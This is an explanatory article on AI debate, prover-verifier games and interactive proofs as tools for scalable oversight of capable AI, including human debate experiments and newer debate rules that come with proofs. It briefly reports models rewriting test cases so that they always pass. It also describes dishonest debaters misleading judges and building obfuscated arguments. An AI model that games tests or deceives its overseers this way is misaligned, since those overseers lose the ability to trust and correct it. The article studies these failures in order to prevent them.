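# Debate, prover-verifier games and the property game: two-agent adversarial training for honest and robust AI

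## Why set two AI agents against each other

In two-agent adversarial training, two AI models play a game against each other under rules meant to make honest or robust answers win. One model might defend an answer while the other looks for flaws in it, or one might set a test that the other has to pass. AI safety researchers study these games mainly as a way to train models on work that people cannot check unaided. The main types are debate, prover-verifier games and challenger-solver games. They draw on game theory and on interactive proofs, a branch of theoretical computer science that dates from the 1980s.

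### The supervision problem

Much of the training of current models is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, some procedure scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training can be no better than the score. Answers in mathematics and programming are often easy to score, because a procedure only has to check whether a number matches or a program passes its tests. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, count such automatic checks among the core drivers of recent progress. They also report that when a check is slightly off, as in badly configured programming environments, models often don't solve the problem and instead edit the test cases so that they always pass. In some cases the dishonesty spread to settings that had nothing to do with code.

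Much valuable work can't be checked automatically, so a person must score it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of drafting a legal contract. A misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, but paying experts to read the whole contract for each training label is prohibitively expensive. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a model reads hundreds of pages of company records and answers yes or no for each law the company may have broken.

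Checking an AI's work can be difficult as well as expensive. Li and colleagues imagine an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. Nobody has told it not to, so it computes hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and writes up the most surprising one. Even an expert would find it very hard to judge the finished paper directly, because the paper need not mention how the result was chosen.

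The general problem is called scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes it as the question of whether an overseer with limited means can evaluate and steer a more capable system while using far fewer resources than that system does. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by how much the human can still contribute. If a person can do the task, such as labelling an image, a model can learn it by imitation. If a person can only recognise a good result, such as a robot's backflip, that judgement can serve as the reward. Harder tasks produce answers whose flaws are too subtle for the person to notice. A model could learn to point those flaws out, but then the person has to judge the criticism, which may have flaws of its own, and so on. They suggest letting competing agents continue this exchange until they reach a statement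 that a person can judge.

### Honest answers and robust behaviour

People who want a "reliable" model may want honest answers or robust behaviour. An answer is honest if the model asserts only what is true as far as it can tell and does not mislead its supervisor. Behaviour is robust if someone who attacks or tests the model, by trying odd inputs or running checks, does not find a failure.

A model can be honest or robust without being both. It might answer every question in a long examination truthfully and still produce dangerous output whenever a request contains a certain strange phrase. A report can also pass every check anyone has thought to run and still be false. A game built to reward one of these qualities therefore does not guarantee the other.

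High average accuracy can also hide a failure that an opponent could exploit. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) considers a weak but trusted AI system that checks programs written by a strong but untrusted one. The paper distinguishes the checker's expected loss, its average chance of a wrong decision over the programs that normally come up, from its worst-case loss, its chance of a wrong decision on the program it is most likely to misjudge. Suppose a checker judges 999 out of 1,000 equally common programs correctly and always accepts the remaining one, which is faulty. Its expected loss is 0.001 and its worst-case loss is 1. This checker is excellent if programs arrive at random, but close to useless if an opponent chooses what to submit, because the opponent will submit the faulty program every time.

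One reason to train against an adversary is that the checker gets more practice on rare failures. In ordinary training, the faulty program would appear once in a thousand tries, so the checker would learn little from it. An opponent rewarded for finding failures keeps presenting that program until the checker learns to reject it.

### Self-play and equilibrium

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman strength through self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself and earns a reward for winning. No human Go player could have told it which move to make next, but self-play worked because it is easy to check who has won a finished game. Irving and colleagues apply this idea to supervision. A novice cannot evaluate a brilliant move alone, but can ask a second copy of the program to criticize it by playing the best reply.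 The novice can then ask for the reply to that, and so on until the game ends and the score can be counted.

Go is a zero-sum game: whatever one player gains, the other loses. Such games have a well-understood solution. Suppose a solver must hide a flaw in one half of a document, and a challenger has time to read only one half. The challenger scores 1 if it finds the flaw and −1 if it doesn't, and the solver scores the opposite. If the challenger always read the first half, the solver would learn to put the flaw in the second. The challenger would then switch halves, and the two could keep switching indefinitely. The only stable outcome is for each to pick a half by a fair coin toss. Both then average zero, and neither can do better by changing its own strategy alone. A pair of strategies with that last property is called an equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium.

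John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees such a resting point in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, provided the players may randomise. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, states it as

$$\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{s_2} u_1(\sigma_1,s_2)=\min_{\sigma_2}\max_{s_1} u_1(s_1,\sigma_2)$$

Here $u_1$ is player 1's payoff, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are single moves, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each move. The left side is the highest expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee if player 2 always finds the most damaging reply. The right side is the lowest expected payoff to which player 2 can limit player 1. By the theorem, the two sides are equal. Their shared value is called the value of the game, and it is zero in the document example.

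The designer of a training game tries to choose rules under which honest or robust play is the equilibrium, then lets self-play find it. This can fail if the rules also have a dishonest equilibrium. Training can fail too, since the minimax theorem doesn't guarantee that two neural networks, each adjusting to the other in small steps, will converge. Irving and colleagues describe how the agents might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty for lack of practice, and then lose to the next dishonest variation.

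### When one player commits first

So far the players have chosen without seeing each other's choices. In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other sees that commitment before responding. This change can alter the outcome even when every payoff stays the same. Conitzer shows this with a standard example, in which each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

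| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose first that the two players move at the same time. Up is a dominant strategy for the row player, meaning that it is the best move whatever the opponent does. It gives the row player 1 instead of 0 against Left, and 3 instead of 2 against Right. The column player can foresee Up and so prefers Left, which gives the column player 1 instead of 0. The result is Up and Left, with 1 for each player.

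If the row player commits to Down before the column player moves, the column player compares 0 for Left with 1 for Right and chooses Right. The row player then gets 2, twice as much as before, by choosing a move that looked worse in every case. The commitment must be binding, because a row player that only announced Down would gain by switching to Up at the last moment and getting 3. A column player that expected this would play Left.

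The leader can do even better by committing to a mixture. If it commits to playing Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, the follower expects a payoff of 0.49 from Left and 0.51 from Right, so it still chooses Right. The leader then averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. This works only if the follower sees the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the distinction disappears as long as the leader can commit to a mixed strategy, because the best one to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy. In the document game, a challenger loses nothing by announcing that it will toss a coin to decide which half to read, but it loses every time if it has to announce the half itself.

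The order of moves matters in AI because a model, once released, stays fixed while others study it. A checker released this way is a leader, whether or not its developers planned for that. Order also affects how useful a guarantee is during training. Li and colleagues contrast debate rules that make honesty a dominant strategy with rules that offer only a Stackelberg guarantee, which means that every dishonest strategy has some reply that beats it. That reply may depend on the dishonest strategy in complicated ways, and the opponent has to discover it. Li and colleagues consider dominant-strategy games much more stable and tractable to train on, which is plausible because the honest player then has a fixed target to learn.

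### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists had a theory of weak supervisors and powerful, untrustworthy experts long before anyone trained a language model. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989, first circulated in 1985), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff held that an efficient procedure for proving theorems should make it possible to prove true theorems and impossible to prove false ones, and that checking a proof should be quick however long it took to find. They introduced the idea of letting the checker, called the verifier, toss coins in secret and question the prover.

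Arora and Barak explain the idea with soft drinks in *Computational Complexity* (2007). Marla says she can tell Coke from Pepsi by taste, and Arthur cannot. While her back is turned, he pours one of each into unmarked cups and places them left and right at random. She then tastes them and says which is which. If she were guessing, she would be right half the time, and her chance of being right in all 50 of 50 rounds would be about one in a quadrillion. If she does get all 50 right, Arthur has good reason to believe she can taste the difference, even though he can't.

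The same method settles a mathematical question, whether two networks of points and lines are different or are the same network with its points relabelled. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it picked. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell, but if they are the same, any prover can only guess, because the shuffled copy could equally have come from either. The coin toss must stay secret in this version, because a prover that saw it could answer correctly every time.

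Two requirements define a valid proof system of this kind:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept with high probability, conventionally at least 2/3.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept with more than a low probability, conventionally 1/3.

The thresholds are a convention, because repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict can make the error as small as desired. Soundness is the more demanding requirement for AI because it covers every possible prover, including ones nobody has built, while training tests a verifier only against the provers that arise during training. A neural network that resists all of those has passed a hard test, but that falls some way short of a proof of soundness.

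Complexity theory groups problems by the resources needed to solve or check them. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. NP is the class in which a "yes" answer comes with a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but checking a given list of names only requires looking up 44,850 pairs. Whether P and NP are the same class is still an open problem.

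IP, for interactive polynomial time, is the class of problems in which a quick verifier that tosses coins can check a "yes" answer by questioning a prover of unlimited power. Arora and Barak show that without the coin tosses IP would equal NP, because the prover could predict every question and hand over the whole conversation in advance as a certificate. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is in PSPACE because a program can explore one line of play, erase it and reuse the memory for the next, although this would take impractically long. Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that the two classes are the same, so a quick verifier can check the outcome of computations that it could never carry out itself.

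Shamir's theorem does not show that a single prover is enough when a computation depends on human judgement. The theorem applies to computations with a precise mathematical definition, and nobody can write human judgement out as a program. A protocol can only ask people questions and use their answers. Theorists model this as an oracle, a box that answers queries but whose workings are not visible, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that IP and PSPACE are no longer equal once computations may consult an oracle. They therefore add a second prover, as capable as the first but with the opposite interest. It can direct the verifier to the step where the argument goes wrong, so that the verifier uses its few human judgements there.

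Guan and colleagues object that debate assumes one of the two provers is arguing for the correct answer, whereas oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model is trustworthy. They propose a single prover that the verifier can rewind to a saved state and question again, so that its answer to one question cannot depend on the others. Their method needs computations whose result would not change if a small fraction of the oracle's answers were wrong, and it is unclear how many real tasks meet this condition.

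The analogy with complexity theory assumes that the supervisor lacks computing time. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that an AI system's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from knowing facts about the world that people haven't learned, and argues that a theory of oversight should start from learning. Irving and colleagues had themselves described the complexity results as only analogies, useful for showing that a weak supervisor need not, in principle, limit what a model can be trained to do.

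In debate, two agents argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, decides who wins. In a prover-verifier game, a prover gives an answer and tries to convince a verifier that it is correct, while the verifier, usually the weaker of the two, learns to accept only correct answers. In a challenger-solver game, the challenger sets a task or a test that the solver has to pass. In the property game, this test is a hidden property, and the solver has to give an answer that the property doesn't catch.

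## Debate as first proposed

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, turned the idea of competing critics into a game with fixed rules. Irving and colleagues set it out in five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which agent wins.
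5. The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, for example to pick the agent that said the most useful true thing. The rules don't assign either agent the false side. Because human judges are expensive, developers can train another model to predict their verdicts and let it decide most of the debates. After training, developers can stop at step 2 and use the answer.

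Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if Alice can't counter that, Bob wins. Alice would also lose if she dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii, since she would be conceding that Bali beats her first answer.

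A full case for Bali would be a huge tree of points and counterpoints. The judge sees only one path through it, which leaves out beaches, prices and jet lag. The judge can infer something about the rest of the tree from that path only if both players are strong, because a strong player would have used a better line of argument if they had one.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others. Where it holds, they hope that both agents tell the truth at every equilibrium, that self-play can find one, and that the resulting agents are about as capable as agents trained without safety measures.

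### What a weak judge can decide

To see how far debate could extend a judge's reach, Irving and colleagues replace the human with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time. It reads the question $q$ and the statements $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$, then outputs 1 if Alice has won and 0 if Bob has. Alice can force a win exactly when

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)=1$$

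Alice can win if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge rules for her. With no statements, the judge can decide only problems in P. One statement by Alice extends this to NP, because her statement is the certificate. Each further turn adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy, and if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, the game covers all of PSPACE.

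The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that every problem in PSPACE has this alternating form. If the right answer is yes, Alice can win whatever Bob says; otherwise, Bob can win whatever Alice says. The judge runs $H$ once, on the moves actually played, and the answer is yes exactly when Alice wins. The argument assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes.

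Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers, and the same method works for a simple sum. Take the list 3, 7, 2, 5, 8, 1, 6, 4, which adds up to 36. The judge has time to look at only one number. Alice claims the total is 40, and Bob disputes it. Alice must give a subtotal for each half of the list, and Bob picks the half whose subtotal he says is wrong. They repeat this with the chosen half until one number is left.

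| Numbers in dispute | Alice's claimed total | Alice's two subtotals | True subtotals | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, 2, 5, 8, 1, 6, 4 | 40 | 17 and 23 | 17 and 19 | the second half |
| 8, 1, 6, 4 | 23 | 11 and 12 | 9 and 10 | the second half |
| 6, 4 | 12 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 4 | the last number |

After three halvings, Alice is committed to the last number being 6. The judge sees that it is 4 and rules for Bob. Alice could have spread her error differently, but her subtotals have to add up to her total, so if a total is false, at least one of its two subtotals is too. If she had said 36 and given true subtotals, Bob would have had nothing false to point to.

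The judge's work grows very slowly as the list gets longer. A list of about a million numbers needs 20 halvings, so the judge checks 20 additions and looks at one number. Bob, however, has to know at every stage which half is wrong. In this example he does, because he can add up the whole list.

Halving works for a simulation in which each step is determined by the last. But if every step includes random noise, Alice can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible on its own while the final outcome is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues left open how to debate such cases naturally.

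### The pixel experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only a few pixels. The judge was a neural network that the researchers had trained beforehand to recognise digits from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, with 59.4% accuracy.

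In each game one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Both named their digit at the start, then took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. They could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them. The winner was the player whose digit the judge then rated more likely. The researchers played the game on every image against all nine false digits and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. The honest player still won on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

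About half of this gain over random pixels came from making the liar name a digit in advance. In a second version, the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won if the judge settled on any wrong one. Accuracy with six pixels was then 74.4%. The rest of the gain came from having an honest player choose some of the evidence. The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the players could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest player could not show a black spot where an 8 would have a line.

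The result shows that honesty can have a large advantage when the evidence is genuine and both sides play well. Irving and colleagues suggest that this is because an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. The experiment provides little evidence about training, because the debaters chose their moves with a search program rather than trained networks. The program tried 10,000 continuations per move and could consult the judge freely. The experiment also doesn't test whether people can follow an argument in words, where a debater can make things up.

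Irving and colleagues also built a website on which people could play a version with words. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. They may say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. An honest player might say that a small rectangle contains a cat's green eye. The liar might answer that it is a blade of grass, and the honest player might point out that grass would continue above and below the rectangle. The honest player usually won these informal games. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for experiments on human judges, warns against drawing strong conclusions from these results, because a judge can ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. This exposes human liars, who find it hard to invent consistent details that fast, but it might not expose an AI system.

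### Persuasion, unequal debaters and the order of play

Irving and colleagues raise the worry that rewarding a powerful AI for convincing people could train it to deceive them. They argue that the obvious remedy, rewarding both agents for appearing honest, would be worse, because the agents could agree on the same lie and neither would have a reason to expose it. They add that ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach an agent to fool whatever scores it. In debate, short statements should make manipulation harder, and one agent can win by pointing out the other's attempt to manipulate the judge.

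These replies make debate look no worse than the alternatives, but they don't establish that it is safe, which depends on the judges. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and an agent trained to win would learn to use this. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests there may be a threshold of judge ability above which debate corrects judges' mistakes and below which it magnifies their biases. Nobody knew whether people were above or below it. Irving and colleagues propose choosing judges by tested ability, training them, or taking a majority vote.

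Another danger is that one debater is much stronger and tells lies that the other can't refute. A simple remedy is to make both debaters copies of the same model. Irving and colleagues would also let each copy read the other's internal activations, the numbers its network computes as it works. A deliberate lie would then be trivial to discover, though perhaps still hard to refute.

Even when the debaters are equally skilled, one side can be easier to argue than the other. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a mathematical version of the pixel game in which debaters reveal true facts one at a time. The honest side is safe if the question depends on no more facts than one debater has time to reveal. If it depends on more, the honest side can lose badly. Suppose the question is whether ten switches are all on, which they are, and each debater can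 reveal five facts. The honest debater shows five switches that are on, while the liar talks about something else. A judge who thinks each remaining switch is equally likely to be on or off, and who doesn't ask why the liar changed the subject, puts the chance that all ten are on at 1 in 32, so the liar wins without saying anything false. A liar can also stall by raising problems that sound serious and take several turns to explain away.

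Moving first or last may also matter. In the six-pixel version of the pixel experiment, when the liar had to name a digit, the honest player won 87.4% of games when it went first and 90.4% when it went second. When the liar didn't have to name a digit, the figures were 67.4% and 81.5%. Irving and colleagues suggest having the debaters speak simultaneously, running the same debate twice with the order reversed, or giving the disadvantaged player extra points, as in Go. In Kovařík and Carey's model, if reversing the order changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth, so developers can use this as a warning sign even when they don't know the right answer.

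### People stand in for the debaters

Most of the remaining doubts were about people, and researchers could study those without waiting for better models. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposed debates in which humans played both debaters and the judge. In an early informal attempt, the lay judge misunderstood the question, which was about theoretical computer science. The honest expert never noticed, and the judge picked the liar as a result. In the next attempt, a judge could ask questions during the debate.

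A team at OpenAI ran a longer series of human debates in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, the report on that work by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about short but confusing physics problems. One problem asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one before a non-expert judge. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

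Free-form debates were far from reliable, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or asked new ones, and the judge couldn't keep track of which objections they had answered. Barnes said in an interview with Filan (2021) that better reading skills wouldn't solve this. If two physicists each claim to have found a mistake in the other's argument, a listener who knows no physics can't tell which claim to pursue.

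The team therefore imposed a structure close to the halving game. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims. The next round dealt with only one disputed claim, and whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate. Later rules let a debater choose which claim to pursue by giving up a small part of their score. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is makes up for the lost points by eventually winning, while a dishonest one keeps losing points searching for a mistake that isn't there.

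Narrowing the debate made ambiguous language more useful to dishonest debaters. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but an increase would make the water spill only if it means the ice and the air together. The debater used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack. An honest opponent had 250 characters to explain the ambiguity to someone who knew little physics.

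The team addressed this with cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy. The copy has no information about which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it has no basis for choosing the meaning of "the iceberg" that would help. If it gives the same meaning every time, the honest debater attacks whichever claim that meaning makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

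People can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes. In one, each debater has a partner who reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and then answers the question. In the theoretical model, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. This result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The team also found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but reported no success rates.

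### Obfuscated arguments

That assumption caused the next failure. Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes was confident that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

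By December 2020 the researchers had concluded that this was a general problem. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe what are now called obfuscated arguments, in which a few steps among very many are wrong and neither debater knows which ones. The honest debater can know that the conclusion is false but be able to reply only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

They show with elementary logic how to build one. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks some other statement A that, as far as either debater knows, is equally likely to be true or false. She then makes two claims:

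- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

The claims "A" and "if A, then F" together imply F, but F is false, and exactly one of the claims is wrong. If A is true, the second claim is wrong. If A is false, the first claim is wrong and the second is true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. Bob knows that F is false but doesn't know whether A is true, so he can only guess which claim to dispute.

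Alice can defend each claim by the same method with a new 50–50 statement. That gives four claims, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After $d$ rounds of splitting there are $2^d$ claims and still only one flaw. Bob has to pick the right branch every time, so

$$\Pr(\text{Bob reaches the flaw}) = \left(\tfrac12\right)^d$$

Bob's chance is 1 in 8 after three rounds, 1 in 1,024 after ten and about 1 in a million after twenty. In the game with eight numbers, his chance was 100% at any depth because he knew every subtotal. The two games can have the same rules and number of rounds, and differ only in what Bob knows about the intermediate steps.

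Checking more steps helps only a little. If the judge could inspect 100 of the 1,024 claims, the chance of finding the false one would still be under 10%. The judge can't rely on how plausible the steps look either, since a randomly chosen claim is true 99.9% of the time in this argument, whose conclusion is false, compared with 100% in a sound one. Barnes and Christiano found that even their honest physics arguments often required a judge to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

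The judge can't let Bob win just for saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, correct argument. In both cases, the judge would see a complicated argument, one debater who vouches for it and another who doubts it but can't find a fault. If the judge sides with the argument, a dishonest debater can win through obfuscation, but if the judge sides with the doubter, no long argument can ever succeed. Banning long arguments made of many dependent steps wouldn't help, because honest arguments often take that form too.

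An honest expert might prefer to argue from the reasons that convinced them, but Barnes and Christiano point out that those reasons often rest on concepts and instincts built up over years, which a lay judge cannot check. If the expert spells out the argument in steps that a layperson can follow, it may become so long that the expert can no longer find an error in it.

This greatly reduces the range of problems the theory covers. Barnes and Christiano estimate that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for problems in MA. In this class, a prover writes out a complete proof and a fast verifier, which may use randomness, checks it. MA excludes the questions debate was meant to settle, whose full argument nobody could write down.

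It is less certain how often obfuscation would occur in practice. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly demonstrated it by experiment. They had constructed several such arguments, looked them over and judged that a practised debater could produce more. Barnes thought that in a familiar field such as mechanics, an expert might sense that an argument was suspicious but would still have to convince the judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, take the problem more seriously because it arose in the human debates without anyone trying to produce it. They propose new rules under which a debater can no longer win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

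## Debate rules with proofs behind them

The original proof of debate's power assumes debaters who can compute anything. Real debaters can't, which makes obfuscated arguments possible. Since 2023, theorists have written new rules for debaters with realistic computational limits. Each set of rules comes with a theorem that holds only for certain kinds of argument.

### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, prevents obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument. "Doubly efficient" means that an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and that the judge does far less work than the debaters.

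In the simplest version, the task is a fixed list of instructions, some of which call for human judgement:

1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if it calls for human judgement.

If Alice's answer is false, at least one step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and Bob can find it by redoing the work. If she made no mistake, any step Bob names will pass the check. The honest side therefore always wins. The human makes the same number of judgements whether the argument has a hundred steps or a million.

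This version assumes that humans would all give the same answer to a question, but careful readers often disagree, so in the second version Alice states a probability for each answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a human rater would call it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, the judge polls raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the study clearly flawed is close enough to 75%. If Bob never objects, the result of the review stands.

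Over the million steps of such a task, an error of one in a million at each step could add up and change the final result completely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the task to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of each human answer shifts by at most some amount $\delta$, the probability of a final "yes" shifts by at most $K\delta$. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises this figure. The number of human answers needed grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the task. Even for $K=1$, though, the published rules require about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step. Constants in such proofs are usually far bigger than practice requires, but the theorem alone doesn't show that a small number of answers would be enough.

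A more basic limit is that Alice has to produce an argument that people could check in full if they had the time. For a large program, she would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In the original game, the debaters avoided this work by expanding only the branch in dispute.

### Putting a probability on each subclaim

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 and revised its proof in July 2026. It brings back the branching, with Alice, the prover, splitting a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the subclaims probabilities and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong.

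Take the claim that nothing in a shipment of three sealed crates is broken. The three subclaims are that the first, second and third crates are intact, and the judge has time to open only one crate. The game is zero-sum, so Bob loses whatever Alice earns:

1. Alice says whether the claim is true, and Bob gives his probability that it is. Alice earns 1/9 of a point multiplied by the probability that Bob gave to her answer.
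2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and then lists the three subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the crates. If these imply a different probability for the main claim, Alice earns a third of the difference if she predicted its direction, and loses as much if she predicted the opposite.
4. Alice picks a crate and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right. The judge opens the crate. Alice earns the full gap between Bob's probability and the truth if she got the direction right, and loses it if she got it wrong.

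Suppose both debaters heard glass break, so they know that one of three crates holds something broken, but not which one. Alice says that all three are intact. Under the original rules, Bob has to choose one crate to dispute, so he catches her only one time in three.

Under the new rules Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each crate a probability of 2/3. These numbers fit together, because exactly one crate is bad. Alice earns nothing in the first three steps. If she then picks a crate and says that Bob's 2/3 is too low, she gains 1/3 when the crate is intact and loses 2/3 when it is broken:

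$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac13-\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23=0$$

Betting that 2/3 is too high also earns zero points on average. If Alice had admitted that something was broken, she would have earned 1/9 of a point in the first step and could have declined to bet after that. Obfuscation no longer benefits Alice because she would need to know where the flaw is, which she doesn't.

Now suppose all three crates are intact and Alice knows it. Bob can try to beat her by claiming there is only a 30% chance that the shipment is undamaged. The table shows what Alice earns on average.

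| Bob's strategy | First answer | Consistency check | Opened crate | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 100% for the claim and for each crate | 0.111 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| 30% for the claim, then about 77% for each crate, which is consistent with it | 0.033 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.267 |
| 30% for the claim, then 100% for each crate | 0.033 | 0.233 | 0 | 0.267 |

The lie saves Bob 0.078 points at the start but loses him 0.233 later. He loses the same amount whether he sticks to the lie until the judge opens a crate or drops it earlier.

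### The stability assumption

Bob was wrong by 70 percentage points about the shipment, but he could spread that error over three crates and be wrong by only about 23 points on each. The stakes triple at each step because Alice could not otherwise make up for the smaller errors.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument $\rho$-stable if small errors in the subclaims can't grow by more than a factor of $\rho$. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then

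$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}]\le\rho\,\varepsilon$$

$\rho$ is 3 for three crates and 1,000 for a thousand. With a thousand crates, Bob can deny a true claim outright while being wrong by only 0.1 percentage points about each crate, so Alice can win almost nothing from him even if she knows what is in every crate.

Other arguments stay stable no matter how many parts they have. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. Overturning that majority would take errors about a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supportive ones. To deny the conclusion, Bob would have to be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about some of the supportive studies, so $\rho$ is 4 whether there are 30 studies or 3,000.

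By the theorem, if Alice knows the right answers and has a stable argument, she can average at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ points against any Bob, where $d$ is the number of times the debate splits a claim. In the crates example, this minimum is 1/9. If Alice lies, some Bob not much more powerful than she is can hold her average close to this minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers truthfully. She therefore answers almost all questions correctly at a Stackelberg equilibrium with her as the leader. In a game like the one with the crates, an error rate below 5% is guaranteed only if the conditions fail on at most about one question in 900.

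Stability matters more for usefulness than for safety. If the only argument for a true claim is unstable, Alice loses and the developer learns nothing, but lying still brings no advantage.

The proof that a suitable Bob exists doesn't show how to build him. It starts with an imaginary Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever a test that Alice could run can tell his estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts the estimates to defeat that test. The number of adjustments is limited, so the finished Bob isn't much larger than Alice. But each adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find this Bob another way. The bound on his size also contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

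An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability through conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the others. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined the paper later, found and fixed the error.

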